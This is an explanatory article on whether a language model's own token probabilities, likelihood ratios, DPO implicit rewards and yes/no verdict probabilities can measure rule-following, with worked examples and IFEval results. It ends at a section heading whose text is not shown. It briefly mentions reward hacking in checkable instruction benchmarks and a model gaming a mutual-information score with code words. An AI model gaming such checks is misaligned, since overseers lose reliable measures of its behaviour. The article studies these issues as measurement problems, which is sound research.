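# Can a Language Model's Own Token Probabilities Measure Whether It Followed a Rule?

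## How token probabilities become a score for rule-following

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and picks one according to these probabilities. Researchers also use these probabilities to score a finished response by adding them up, comparing them under two conditions, or reading off a single one. Some have proposed such scores as a measure of whether the response followed a written rule, such as "use no commas" or "do not flatter the user".

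Token probabilities directly measure only how probable a response is, not whether it is good or follows the rule. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, illustrate the difference between quality and rule-following with a request for a brief summary of the solar system that mentions no planet by name. A fuller, more informative answer that mentions Earth and Mars breaks this rule, while "Objects in space around a star" follows it but gives almost no information. Experiments are needed to find out whether token probabilities also carry information about compliance, meaning whether a response follows the rule as determined independently of the score.

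### From one token to a whole response

At each position the model computes one raw number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each probability therefore depends on everything before it: the prompt, any rule in the prompt, and the response up to that point. If x stands for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

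P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a response has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09. For a response of several hundred tokens, the product becomes too small to work with easily, so practitioners use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. A log-probability, or "logprob", is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and negative for any other. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) describes a model that labels a lukewarm remark about a restaurant as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 98%, while "Positive" has −4.8219, or about 0.8%.

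The log-likelihood of a response is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. For the four-token example, it is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 − 0.11 = −2.41. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-likelihood, −0.60. Perplexity is an older measure that carries the same information. It is the exponential of the negative per-token log-likelihood, here 1.83. Roughly, this corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 1.83 equally likely tokens at each step.

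A response twice as long with the same token probabilities has a log-likelihood of −4.82 but the same per-token average, so only the sum penalises length. However, the average can hide a violation in a long response. A forbidden comma with a probability of 0.01 would lower the sum by 4.6, but it would lower the average of a 300-token response by only about 0.015.

A researcher can score any response, including one the model did not write, by running the model over it once and reading the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The researcher can therefore score the same response under two prompts or two versions of a model.

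### Three scores for one rule

Suppose a user asks what to take to the beach, and the prompt contains the rule "use no commas". One response reads "Pack a towel and some water and a hat." The other reads "Pack a towel, some water, and a hat." Both answer the question equally well, but only the first follows the rule. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Response without commas | Response with commas |
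|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, rule in the prompt | −12.0 | −11.5 |
| Log-likelihood, no rule in the prompt | −14.0 | −9.9 |
| Rule-conditioned ratio | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Log-likelihood after further training, rule in the prompt | −10.0 | −14.5 |
| Implicit reward (constant of 0.1) | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Verdict probability | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The simplest score is the likelihood of the response with the rule in the prompt. In the table, this score ranks the response that breaks the rule above the one that follows it. English speakers normally put commas in a list, and the rule narrows the gap between the two sentences but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging over tokens doesn't correct the ranking here. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the per-token values are −1.20 for the response that follows the rule and −1.05 for the one that breaks it.

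A likelihood ratio is meant to remove influences on the score that are unrelated to the rule. The rule-conditioned ratio is the log-likelihood of the response with the rule in the prompt, minus its log-likelihood without the rule or with another rule. It is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. Adding the rule made the comma-free sentence about seven times more probable and cut the other sentence's probability to about a fifth, so the comma-free sentence now scores higher, regardless of which is more common in English. Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) use a related score as a training signal in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*. They write several constitutions (short lists of principles) and compare a response's probability under the constitution that prompted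 it with its average probability under all of them.

The other form of the ratio keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. It compares the response's log-likelihood under a trained model with its log-likelihood under the reference model, the earlier version from which training started. The difference, multiplied by a constant, is the implicit reward, which measures how much training raised or lowered the response's probability. The formula contains no rule, so the implicit reward can track a rule such as "use no commas" only if the training data or the prompt introduced it.

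To get the verdict probability, the researcher shows the model the response and asks whether it followed the rule. The score is the probability of the token "yes", regardless of what the model would write. Heo and colleagues offer two options, (A) for followed and (B) for not followed, and use the probability of "A". Because some probability goes to other tokens, they also compute a normalised score, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If the model gave "yes" 0.72 and "no" 0.18 for the comma-free sentence, the normalised score would be 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, as in the table. In a related method, verbalised confidence, the model writes a number from 0 to 9 as ordinary text, so the researcher doesn't need access to token probabilities.

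Token probabilities have been used to enforce written principles since at least 2022, when Anthropic published a training method called Constitutional AI. According to Fränken and colleagues, the method used a small set of principles to compute log-probabilities of responses, then used those log-probabilities to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses during reinforcement learning. The log-probabilities replaced labels that people would otherwise have had to supply. Heo and colleagues trace the verdict probability, often called P(true), to work by Kadavath and colleagues, also from 2022.

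### Why use the model's own probabilities

The main attraction of these scores is that they need little extra computing or data. In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the *RLHF Book* describes it, developers collect human judgments about which responses are better, train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. This takes more computing, data and time than simple fine-tuning on example answers. A log-likelihood needs no human labels and no second model, and when the model has just written the response, it has already computed the probabilities. A ratio takes an extra pass over the same text, and a verdict takes a pass over a short question. The implicit reward needs two sets of weights, but any developer who has trained a model already has the earlier version.

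Developers already use token probabilities to decide when to trust an output. Dong recommends sending a classification to a human when the top two labels have similar logprobs, or accepting it only when the label's probability is above a threshold such as 90%. Together AI's *Log probabilities*, a guide from a company that hosts open models, describes running a cheap model first and passing the cases it is uncertain about to a stronger one. A score for rule-following would extend this practice to instructions. Heo and colleagues imagine a counselling assistant told to avoid topics that might cause trauma, where a sign of doubt about compliance could trigger a review before the message is sent.

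The two guides give different advice on longer text. Dong proposes using the average logprob of an answer to measure how well retrieved documents support it. Together AI advises against using logprobs for open-ended generation because they measure certainty about tokens, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer. That warning applies most strongly to the likelihood of a whole response. The verdict probability partly avoids the problem by reducing the task to a choice between two labels, though the model can also be confident in the wrong label.

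### Who can obtain the probabilities

The scores differ in the access they require. A developer can compute the likelihood of a response the model has just written from the logprobs of its output tokens. A normalised verdict needs the probabilities of two candidate tokens at one position. The rule-conditioned ratio requires more access because it scores a fixed text under a prompt that did not produce it, so the provider must return probabilities for text the developer supplies. The implicit reward requires these probabilities from both versions of the model.

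In late 2026 most of the leading closed models do not meet even the first of these requirements. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so logprobs remain possible for those three with reasoning switched off. Even when a model returns logprobs, some requests for them can fail. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user's tests of GPT-5.2 returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error on any request for two or more alternatives. A normalised verdict may well need those alternatives.

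Reasoning also changes what a logprob measures. If a model first writes hidden reasoning that settles on a comma-free sentence, the probability of that sentence given the reasoning may be close to 1, even if its probability given the prompt alone is low. Publishing the logprobs of the final answer would not reveal the probability given the prompt alone.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong), but has since withdrawn them for newer models. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the feature had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 and then stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the system was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

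xAI's *Chat Completions* reference lists logprobs as unsupported from grok-4.20 onward, and the service silently ignores requests for them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, lists the logprob setting as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, remain the practical choice. vLLM, a program for running such models on one's own hardware, returns logprobs for every token of a supplied prompt, which a ratio requires, and can also return them for chosen tokens such as "yes" and "no". Together AI returns per-token logprobs for responses from the models it hosts. An outside researcher can therefore compute all three scores on an open-weight model, although the implicit reward also requires the developer to have released the reference model. The researcher cannot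 repeat the full comparison on the strongest closed models.

### Testing a score

Testing the score requires an independent judgment of whether each response followed the rule. For a rule like "use no commas", a program can check by searching the response for commas. Heo and colleagues use IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. Such a program can't decide whether a response flatters the user, so for rules like that researchers use an external judge, a separate language model that grades the response against the rule. Fränken and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two responses better fitted the principles in a constitution, and shuffled the order of the responses so that position would not affect the result. Human raters are a third option, but their labels often record which response they like better overall. Unless raters are told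 to judge only the rule, such labels measure quality and compliance together.

Three statistics summarise how well a score agrees with these standards. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the score ranks a random compliant response above a random non-compliant one. If three compliant responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two non-compliant ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the compliant response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank non-compliant responses above compliant ones.

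Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the response labelled better gets the higher score. The two responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt, whereas AUROC commonly pools responses to many prompts. This matters for likelihoods because some prompts call for long or unusual answers, which have low log-likelihoods whether or not they follow the rule. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes much of that variation, so the same score can look better on pairwise accuracy than on AUROC.

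Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 50 responses a verdict probability of 0.8, about 40 of them should comply. A model that gave every compliant response 0.60 and every non-compliant one 0.55 would rank them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but would be poorly calibrated. A score can also be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between responses, as when 70% of responses comply and every response gets 0.7. Calibration applies directly only to the verdict probability. A response with a probability of 0.00001 does not have a 0.001% chance of having followed the rule. Converting a log-likelihood or a ratio into a probability of compliance requires fitting to labelled examples, which brings back part of the work the score was meant to avoid.

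## What a likelihood comparison can show in theory

A rule-conditioned ratio measures how strongly a response indicates that a particular rule was in the prompt. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. This ratio is not a measure of compliance, because a response can break a rule while clearly indicating that the rule was in the prompt, or follow a rule without any sign that the prompt included it.

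### The ratio as evidence about the prompt

Suppose an experimenter draws a rule R at random from a list, adds it to a request x, and has a model write a response y. For someone who sees the response but not the rule, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the experimenter drew R:

P(R | x, y) = P(R | x) × P(y | x, R) / P(y | x)

P(R | x) is the prior probability, the chance of drawing R in the first place. P(R | x, y) is the posterior probability, the chance that R was the rule given the response. P(y | x) is the probability of the response averaged over every rule on the list, weighted by the chance of drawing each one. Dividing both sides by the prior and taking logarithms gives:

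log P(y | x, R) − log P(y | x) = log [ P(R | x, y) / P(R | x) ]

The left side is the rule-conditioned ratio. The right side is the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the response multiplies the probability that R was in the prompt. A ratio of 0 means that probability is unchanged, and a ratio of 0.69 means it doubles.

This identity requires the baseline to be the average over the whole list. Researchers often use a single alternative instead, such as one rival rule or no rule. The ratio then equals the change in the odds between the prompt with the original rule and the alternative prompt.

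For example, suppose a response has a log-likelihood of −40 under one rule and −43 under a rival. The difference is 3, and e³ is about 20, so the response is about 20 times more probable under the first rule. If both rules were equally likely beforehand, the posterior odds in favor of the first rule are about 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If the experimenter used the rival 99 times as often, the same log-likelihoods would give odds of about 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

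The 95% is the probability that the first rule was in the prompt, not that the response followed it. Suppose the first rule is "use no commas", the rival is "write at least 200 words", and the response is one short line containing a comma. The response breaks the first rule, but it could easily be 20 times more probable under the first prompt than under the rival, because short, plain lines are much more typical of the first prompt.

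### Whether the probabilities fit together

The 95% is correct in this experiment because the random draw and the model's sampling probabilities together define a joint distribution over rules and responses. If a person or another model wrote the response, the 95% applies only to a hypothetical case in which the scoring model wrote it.

A stronger reading treats the ratio as the estimate the model would output if asked which rule was in the prompt. This assumes that the model's conditional probabilities all come from one joint distribution, so that P(y | x, R), computed with the rule in the prompt, is consistent with P(R | x, y), computed by showing the model the response and asking for the rule. The model computes these in separate passes over different text, and its training doesn't guarantee that they are consistent.

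*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on short statements. In one example, the speaker's favourite author was either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and the evidence was that the speaker preferred reading social observers. The researchers measured how much more probable the evidence was after one name than after the other. By Bayes' rule, this determines how far the evidence should shift the odds between the two names. They then put the evidence first and measured how far the odds actually shifted.

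Across 6,460 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Every model shifted too little. For the ten models in the main comparison, the slope relating actual to predicted shifts was between 0.30 and 0.48, whereas a coherent model would have a slope of 1. At those slopes, a log-likelihood gap of 3 would correspond to a direct estimate of roughly 71% to 81%, rather than 95%. Larger models were more coherent, but the study covered only base models, which are trained only to predict text, and none was near the size of today's leading systems.

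In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether newer models violate the basic laws of probability. For example, a model violates one if it gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, because the two should add up to 1. When they asked related forecasting questions in separate chats, they found violations in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked the same questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A rule-conditioned ratio compares probabilities from separate prompts, so it resembles the separate chats, where violations were more common.

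Filbry and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering brought models' updates close to Bayes' rule on problems with an exact solution. However, the models calculated the updated probabilities and wrote them down, and accurate written calculations don't guarantee that the likelihoods they assign to ordinary responses under different prompts are coherent.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines a further requirement, called a martingale condition. As a model conditions on its own answers, its predictions should not drift on average. If they drift, its outputs don't behave like Bayesian updates from one fixed prior.

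### Two counterexamples

Even a perfectly coherent model would give misleading log-likelihood ratios for some responses. Suppose the rule is "do not swear", a user asks what to take to the beach, and the response is "Pack a towel and some water and a hat." Assistants almost never swear when answering that question, so adding the rule barely changes the response's probability. If the log-likelihood is −14.00 without the rule and −13.99 with it, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.01. The response complies fully but provides almost no evidence that the rule was in the prompt.

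Suppose, as an idealisation, that adding a rule stops a model from writing any response that breaks it and leaves the relative probabilities of all other responses unchanged. If a fraction q of the model's responses would have complied anyway, the rule multiplies the probability of each compliant response by 1/q. Every compliant response then has a log-likelihood ratio of −log q, which is 0.01 when 99% comply by default and 2.3 when 10% do. Every violation has a ratio of minus infinity. A finite ratio would therefore prove compliance, but its size would depend only on how rare compliance was without the rule.

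Unlike this ideal, real models still give some probability to violations when the rule is in the prompt, and the rule can also change their tone, length or choice of content. The ratios for compliant responses and violations can therefore overlap.

The opposite error occurs when a response states the rule and then breaks it: "I will avoid commas as you asked. Pack a towel, some water, and a hat." Suppose the first sentence has a log-likelihood of −8 with the rule in the prompt and −25 without it, which adds 17 to the ratio. If the list contributes −1.6, as in the beach example, the total is +15.4, compared with only +2.0 for the comma-free answer in that example.

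A log ratio of 15.4 multiplies the odds that the rule was in the prompt by almost five million. This inference about the prompt is sound, because hardly anyone writes that opening announcement unless asked to avoid commas, but it is no evidence that the response complied. Scoring only the list would fix this case, but the researcher would first have to find the announcement and decide to exclude it.

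### Mutual information and its ceiling

The ratio can also describe a model's behaviour as a whole. Mutual information is the average rule-conditioned ratio over many rules and the responses a model writes under them:

I(R; Y | x) = average of [ log P(y | x, R) − log P(y | x) ]

It is zero when the rule has no effect on the responses. With C equally likely rules, it reaches its maximum of log C when the rule can be identified with certainty from every response.

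The exact calculation requires the response's probability under every possible rule. Fränken and colleagues, whose training method SAMI increases mutual information between constitutions and responses, use a lower bound called InfoNCE instead. It averages the comparison between constitutions described earlier, with yⱼ as the response written under Rⱼ, one of C constitutions:

average over j of log [ P(yⱼ | x, Rⱼ) / ( (P(yⱼ | x, R₁) + … + P(yⱼ | x, R_C)) / C ) ]

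The numerator is also one of the C terms averaged in the denominator, so the average is at least 1/C of the numerator, even if the response is impossible under every other constitution. The fraction therefore cannot exceed C, and its logarithm cannot exceed log C, which is 0.69 for two constitutions, 1.39 for four and 4.61 for a hundred.

With two rules, the response with log-likelihoods of −40 and −43 scores 0.64. Widening the gap from 3 to 30 would add only 0.05, because near its ceiling the score barely changes between strong and overwhelming evidence. Scores based on different numbers of rules are not directly comparable. The score also depends on which rules are compared, because "use no commas" is easier to tell apart from "write a poem" than from "use very few commas".

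Fränken and colleagues combine this bound with a second one to get a more stable estimate. The second bound keeps the constitution fixed and compares the response written under it with the responses written under the other constitutions. Both bounds are higher when rules and responses are reliably linked.

A model's responses can depend on a rule without following it. Suppose one model always obeys the rules "use no commas" and "use many commas", while another always does the opposite. You can identify the rule equally well from either model's responses, so the two models have the same mutual information. Each response from the disobedient model also has a positive ratio, because that model is more likely to use commas when told not to. A model could also reach the maximum mutual information by starting its responses with a different code word for each rule.

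Fränken and colleagues hypothesise that pretrained models already have a weak link between a written principle and the behaviour it describes. Maximising mutual information strengthens whatever link is already there. The researchers warn that optimising the objective too far can produce "gibberish", and they limit the number of training updates in the early rounds to keep the model close to its starting point.

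### Where the implicit reward comes from

The implicit reward compares two models instead of two prompts. It comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of responses, one labelled better than the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to find the model that maximises:

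average reward(x, y) − β × KL(P_new ‖ P_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log P_new(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) over responses from the new model. The constant β controls how heavily the objective penalises this movement.

For each prompt, the model that maximises this objective is:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

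The formula for P* starts with the reference model's probabilities, raises those of high-reward responses, and divides by Z(x) so that they add up to 1. Z(x) is the sum of P_ref(y | x) × exp(reward(x, y) / β) over all possible responses. Written in terms of P*, the objective is β log Z(x) − β × KL(P_new ‖ P*). The choice of new model doesn't affect Z(x), and the KL divergence is zero when the new model equals P* and positive otherwise, so P* maximizes the objective.

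Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

reward(x, y) = β [ log P*(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The term with the brackets is the implicit reward. The other term, β log Z(x), depends on the prompt but not on the response. Calculating it would require summing over every possible response, which is impractical.

DPO avoids this calculation by using only differences between rewards. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. β log Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the difference. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) omits the term for this reason when ranking several responses to one prompt.

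The missing term is a problem for setting a fixed cut-off above which a response counts as compliant. The table gives an invented example. Each prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model assigns them equal probability. The true reward is 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it, and β is 1.

| The two responses | Probabilities after training | Implicit rewards | Prompt-only term |
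|---|---|---|---|
| One follows the rule, one breaks it | 0.73 and 0.27 | +0.38 and −0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both follow the rule | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Both break the rule | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

When only one of the two responses follows the rule, the implicit reward ranks them correctly. But it is zero both when the two responses follow the rule and when both break it, so no cut-off can separate these cases. More preference data wouldn't help. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to a reward function any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot reveal that amount.

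A sharp drop in the implicit reward at one token does not necessarily locate a violation. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO token by token and shows that the scaled log-ratio at each step equals the reward for that token plus the change in expected future reward. A low value at a comma could therefore mean that the comma itself was penalised, or that it made a poor continuation more likely. When the log-ratios are summed over the whole response, the changes in expected future reward cancel except for the value of the starting point, which plays the same role as β log Z(x).

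### Which reward the model has learned

The reward in the derivation reflects whatever determined the preference labels, which need not be whether the answer followed a rule. If people preferred a clear answer with commas to a vague one without them, a model that fits their choices will give the answer with commas the higher implicit reward, even if the prompt prohibits commas.

To obtain a reward specific to the rule, developers would need labels that depend only on whether each response followed it. They would also need pairs in which one response complies and the other doesn't, because otherwise the model cannot learn from the labels to tell compliance from violation. If the rule varies between examples, it must appear in the prompt.

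Even then, the identity is exact only for the model that maximises the objective, which training approximates in practice. Chen and colleagues describe the implicit reward as an imperfect proxy even for the general human preferences behind it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward function, though not necessarily a smooth or well-behaved one. So the fact that a model's probabilities can be written as a reward is no evidence that the reward is for following a particular rule.

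### Estimating, predicting and stating a probability

A separate objection applies to all of these scores, including the verdict probability. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that researchers often confuse three tasks:

- estimating how often a piece of text occurs;
- predicting the best response;
- stating how probable an event is.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained to imitate text should write "heads" as often as the text it learned from does, which may not be 70% of the time, because people don't report every outcome equally often. A model trained to guess the result correctly should always write "heads", the more likely result, so its probability for that token should be close to 1. Only a model asked to state the chance of heads should write "70%".

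Wagner and Abend conclude that many reports of overconfidence rest on a "category error". A model rewarded in training for choosing the best answer should concentrate its probability on that answer, so they think it is a mistake to call the model badly calibrated because answers it gives a probability of 0.95 are right only 70% of the time. They recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its output, which they call second-order prediction. They acknowledge that current models often do this poorly, but think better training could correct this.

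For rule-following, the argument applies most directly to the verdict probability. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a response complied, a model trained to give the most accurate one-word verdict should always answer "yes", so its probability for "yes" could be close to 1 rather than 0.7. By the same argument, verbalised confidence would be the better measure in principle.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) ran a small test of whether token probabilities match real odds. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten requests, such as flipping a coin, rolling a die and picking a bingo ball, and collected five responses to each version of each request. Every response was valid. But when asked to flip a fair coin, both models gave "heads" a probability above 0.99. When asked to roll a fair die, GPT-4.1 gave its answer a probability of about 0.92, although the true chance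 was 0.17. In follow-up conversations, both models could describe the correct odds.

These results also show a problem with using likelihood to measure compliance. When told to choose fairly or at random, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.999 for the coin and 0.04 for the bingo ball. A likelihood threshold between these values would classify only the coin answer as compliant, even though both answers satisfied the request, because the bingo request allows many more valid answers.

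*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) raises a similar concern about formal constraints on text. It proposes adjusting each raw token probability using the shape of the distribution around it, to estimate whether the token is an acceptable continuation. A low probability would then count differently when many continuations are acceptable than when there is one obvious choice.

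### When token probabilities do track the world

Training on text can produce meaningful probabilities if researchers add up the probabilities of the different ways of expressing the same answer. A fact has many possible wordings, which is why *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes token-level calibration as not particularly meaningful. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, group responses by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that express it, which they estimate by generating 50 responses to each question and counting how many give that answer.

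They also explain why these probabilities should be accurate. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that follows. Suppose a model gives 70% to its most probable answer on each of a set of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Slightly lowering the probability of every wording of those answers would reduce the penalty. If this correction is easy to learn, pretraining should already have made it. To make the correction, the model needs a good estimate, before it writes the first token, of which answer it will give.

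More than 650 evaluations on mathematics and factual questions largely supported this theory. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Models trained further to act as assistants were often overconfident. One family of models remained fairly well calibrated after training on example answers, but not after subsequent DPO training.

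Nakkiran and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Wagner and Abend, but both groups expect training for high rewards to make token probabilities diverge from the chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues show that Wagner and Abend's objection is too broad for base models answering simple questions directly, but it remains strong for the assistants that people actually ask to follow rules.

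Grouping responses by compliance instead of meaning would estimate how likely the model is to comply with the next request. For example, a researcher could generate 50 responses, use a program to check each for commas, and find that 80% have none. That percentage would not show whether a particular response complied, which the researcher would already know from the program's check. Without a reliable checker, the researcher could not form the groups.

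Wagner and Abend's argument rules out reading a "yes" probability of 0.95 as a 95% chance of compliance, but overconfident scores can still rank responses correctly. Experiments would have to show whether training preserves the score differences needed for ranking.

### When the model reasons first

Models that reason before answering make the likelihood itself harder to compute. Such a model first writes a passage of reasoning z, then a response that depends on it. The probability of the response given the prompt is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model could have written:

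P(y | x, R) = sum over all z of P(z | x, R) × P(y | x, R, z)

Suppose 60% of the model's reasoning passages mention the no-commas rule. The model writes a particular comma-free sentence with probability 0.9 after those passages and 0.05 after the other 40%. The sentence's overall probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. An estimate from a single passage would be either 0.9 or 0.05, both far from 0.56.

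Scoring a response using the reasoning passage that produced it is particularly misleading. Passages in which the model noticed the rule account for 0.54 of the comma-free sentence's total probability of 0.56, so if the model wrote that sentence, there is a 96% chance that it had noticed the rule. A researcher who scores each response using its own reasoning would therefore usually record 0.9 for this sentence instead of 0.56.

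The correct method is to generate many new reasoning passages from the prompt, calculate the response's probability after each, and average those probabilities rather than their logarithms. In this example, averaging the logarithms and converting back would give 0.28 instead of 0.56.

This method can still fail for longer responses, because the exact wording may be likely only after rare passages that contain a draft of it, and extremely unlikely after all others. If one passage in 10,000 contains the draft, a sample of 50 will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated probability will be far too low. A rule-conditioned ratio needs two such estimates, one with the rule and one without, and an error in either can be larger than the effect the researcher wants to measure.

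The probability of a broad category is easier to estimate than that of an exact wording. With 50 samples, the share of comma-free responses has a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points. A researcher can estimate verdicts the same way, by asking the model to judge a response many times and counting how often its reasoning ends in "yes". However, this share may not be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the samples.

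## Tests on rules that a program can check

Heo and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of how well models estimate their own compliance, using rules that a program can check. The likelihood of a response was little better than guessing at separating compliance from violation, and it did best where violating responses were longer. Asking the model about the response worked better, but mainly when the violation was obvious.

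### How the program decides

The rules and the checking programs come from IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 25 types of rule cover keywords, language, length, content, format, letter case, combined tasks, openings and endings, and punctuation. For example, a response may have to include a keyword at least three times or use only capital letters. To build the prompts, the researchers attached one to three rules to a task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the prompts by hand.

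A program can misjudge even these rules. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a strict text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. IFEval also has a loose check, which tests eight versions of the response, some without asterisks or without the first or last line, and passes the response if any version passes. But the loose check can wrongly pass an answer that exceeds its word limit, because deleting a line may bring it under the limit. For GPT-4, the strict check passed 83.6% of rules and the loose check 85.4%, so the two disagreed on fewer than 2 rules in 100. Label errors that rare can't explain a score that performs no better than guessing.

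The program checks only whether a response follows the rule. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this kind because a response that ignores the request can score as well as one that answers it fully. This is a defect when ranking models, but it is useful when testing a compliance score because the label doesn't depend on the quality of the answer.

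### Scoring the models' own responses

Heo and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Phi-3-mini. All are small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, so the results come from an earlier generation of models. Each model answered the IFEval prompts, and the checking program found that the models followed the rules 54% to 64% of the time.

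The researchers then calculated six scores for each response. Three use the probabilities of the response's own tokens:

- perplexity;
- sequence probability, which ranks responses exactly as the log-likelihood does;
- mean token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each step.

The other three come from asking the model about the response. They are the verdict probability, its normalised version, and verbalised confidence on the scale from 0 to 9.

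No score did well. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.48 across the four models, entropy 0.44 to 0.50, and verbalised confidence 0.50 to 0.53. The verdict probability had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.51, or 0.47 to 0.57 after normalisation. Sequence probability had the widest range, from 0.48 for Phi-3-mini to 0.61 for the larger Llama model.

Perplexity may have performed poorly partly because the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A model therefore wrote a forbidden comma only when a comma was the most probable token at that point, so the violation did not stand out as improbable.

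Verbalised confidence had a different handicap because its prompt was to rate the output's "overall performance", with no specific question about the rule. A model that answered properly would give a high number to an excellent response that broke a minor rule. The prompt for the verdict probability did not have this problem.

### Three confounds

Heo and colleagues identified three features of IFEval responses that make these numbers hard to interpret, one of which is length. Responses from the smaller Llama model averaged 241 tokens when they complied and 298 when they did not. Sequence probability falls as a response gets longer, so it can rank compliant responses higher without any information about the rule. The difference in length also varies by rule. For rules about the opening or ending of a response, violations were longer in all four models, but Mistral's responses to keyword rules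 were longer when they complied (281 tokens against 249).

Quality is another confound. The researchers asked GPT-4 to grade how well each response performed its task, then compared the smaller Llama model's average verbalised confidence in four groups:

| | High task quality | Low task quality |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 7.53 | 7.00 |
| Broke the rule | 7.42 | 6.64 |

High-quality responses had average ratings 0.53 or 0.78 higher than low-quality ones, while following the rule instead of breaking it raised the average by only 0.11 or 0.36. As a result, a good response that broke the rule received a higher average rating than a poor response that followed it.

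The models' errors also differed in severity. GPT-4 rated, on a ten-point scale, how closely each response followed its instructions. Compliant responses scored 1.11 points higher than violations for the larger Llama model and 0.54 points higher for the smaller one. The smaller model made more near misses, which are harder to detect. The two models' scores on their own responses therefore depend on both how well each model recognises violations and how hard its own violations are to recognise.

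### Results after removing the confounds

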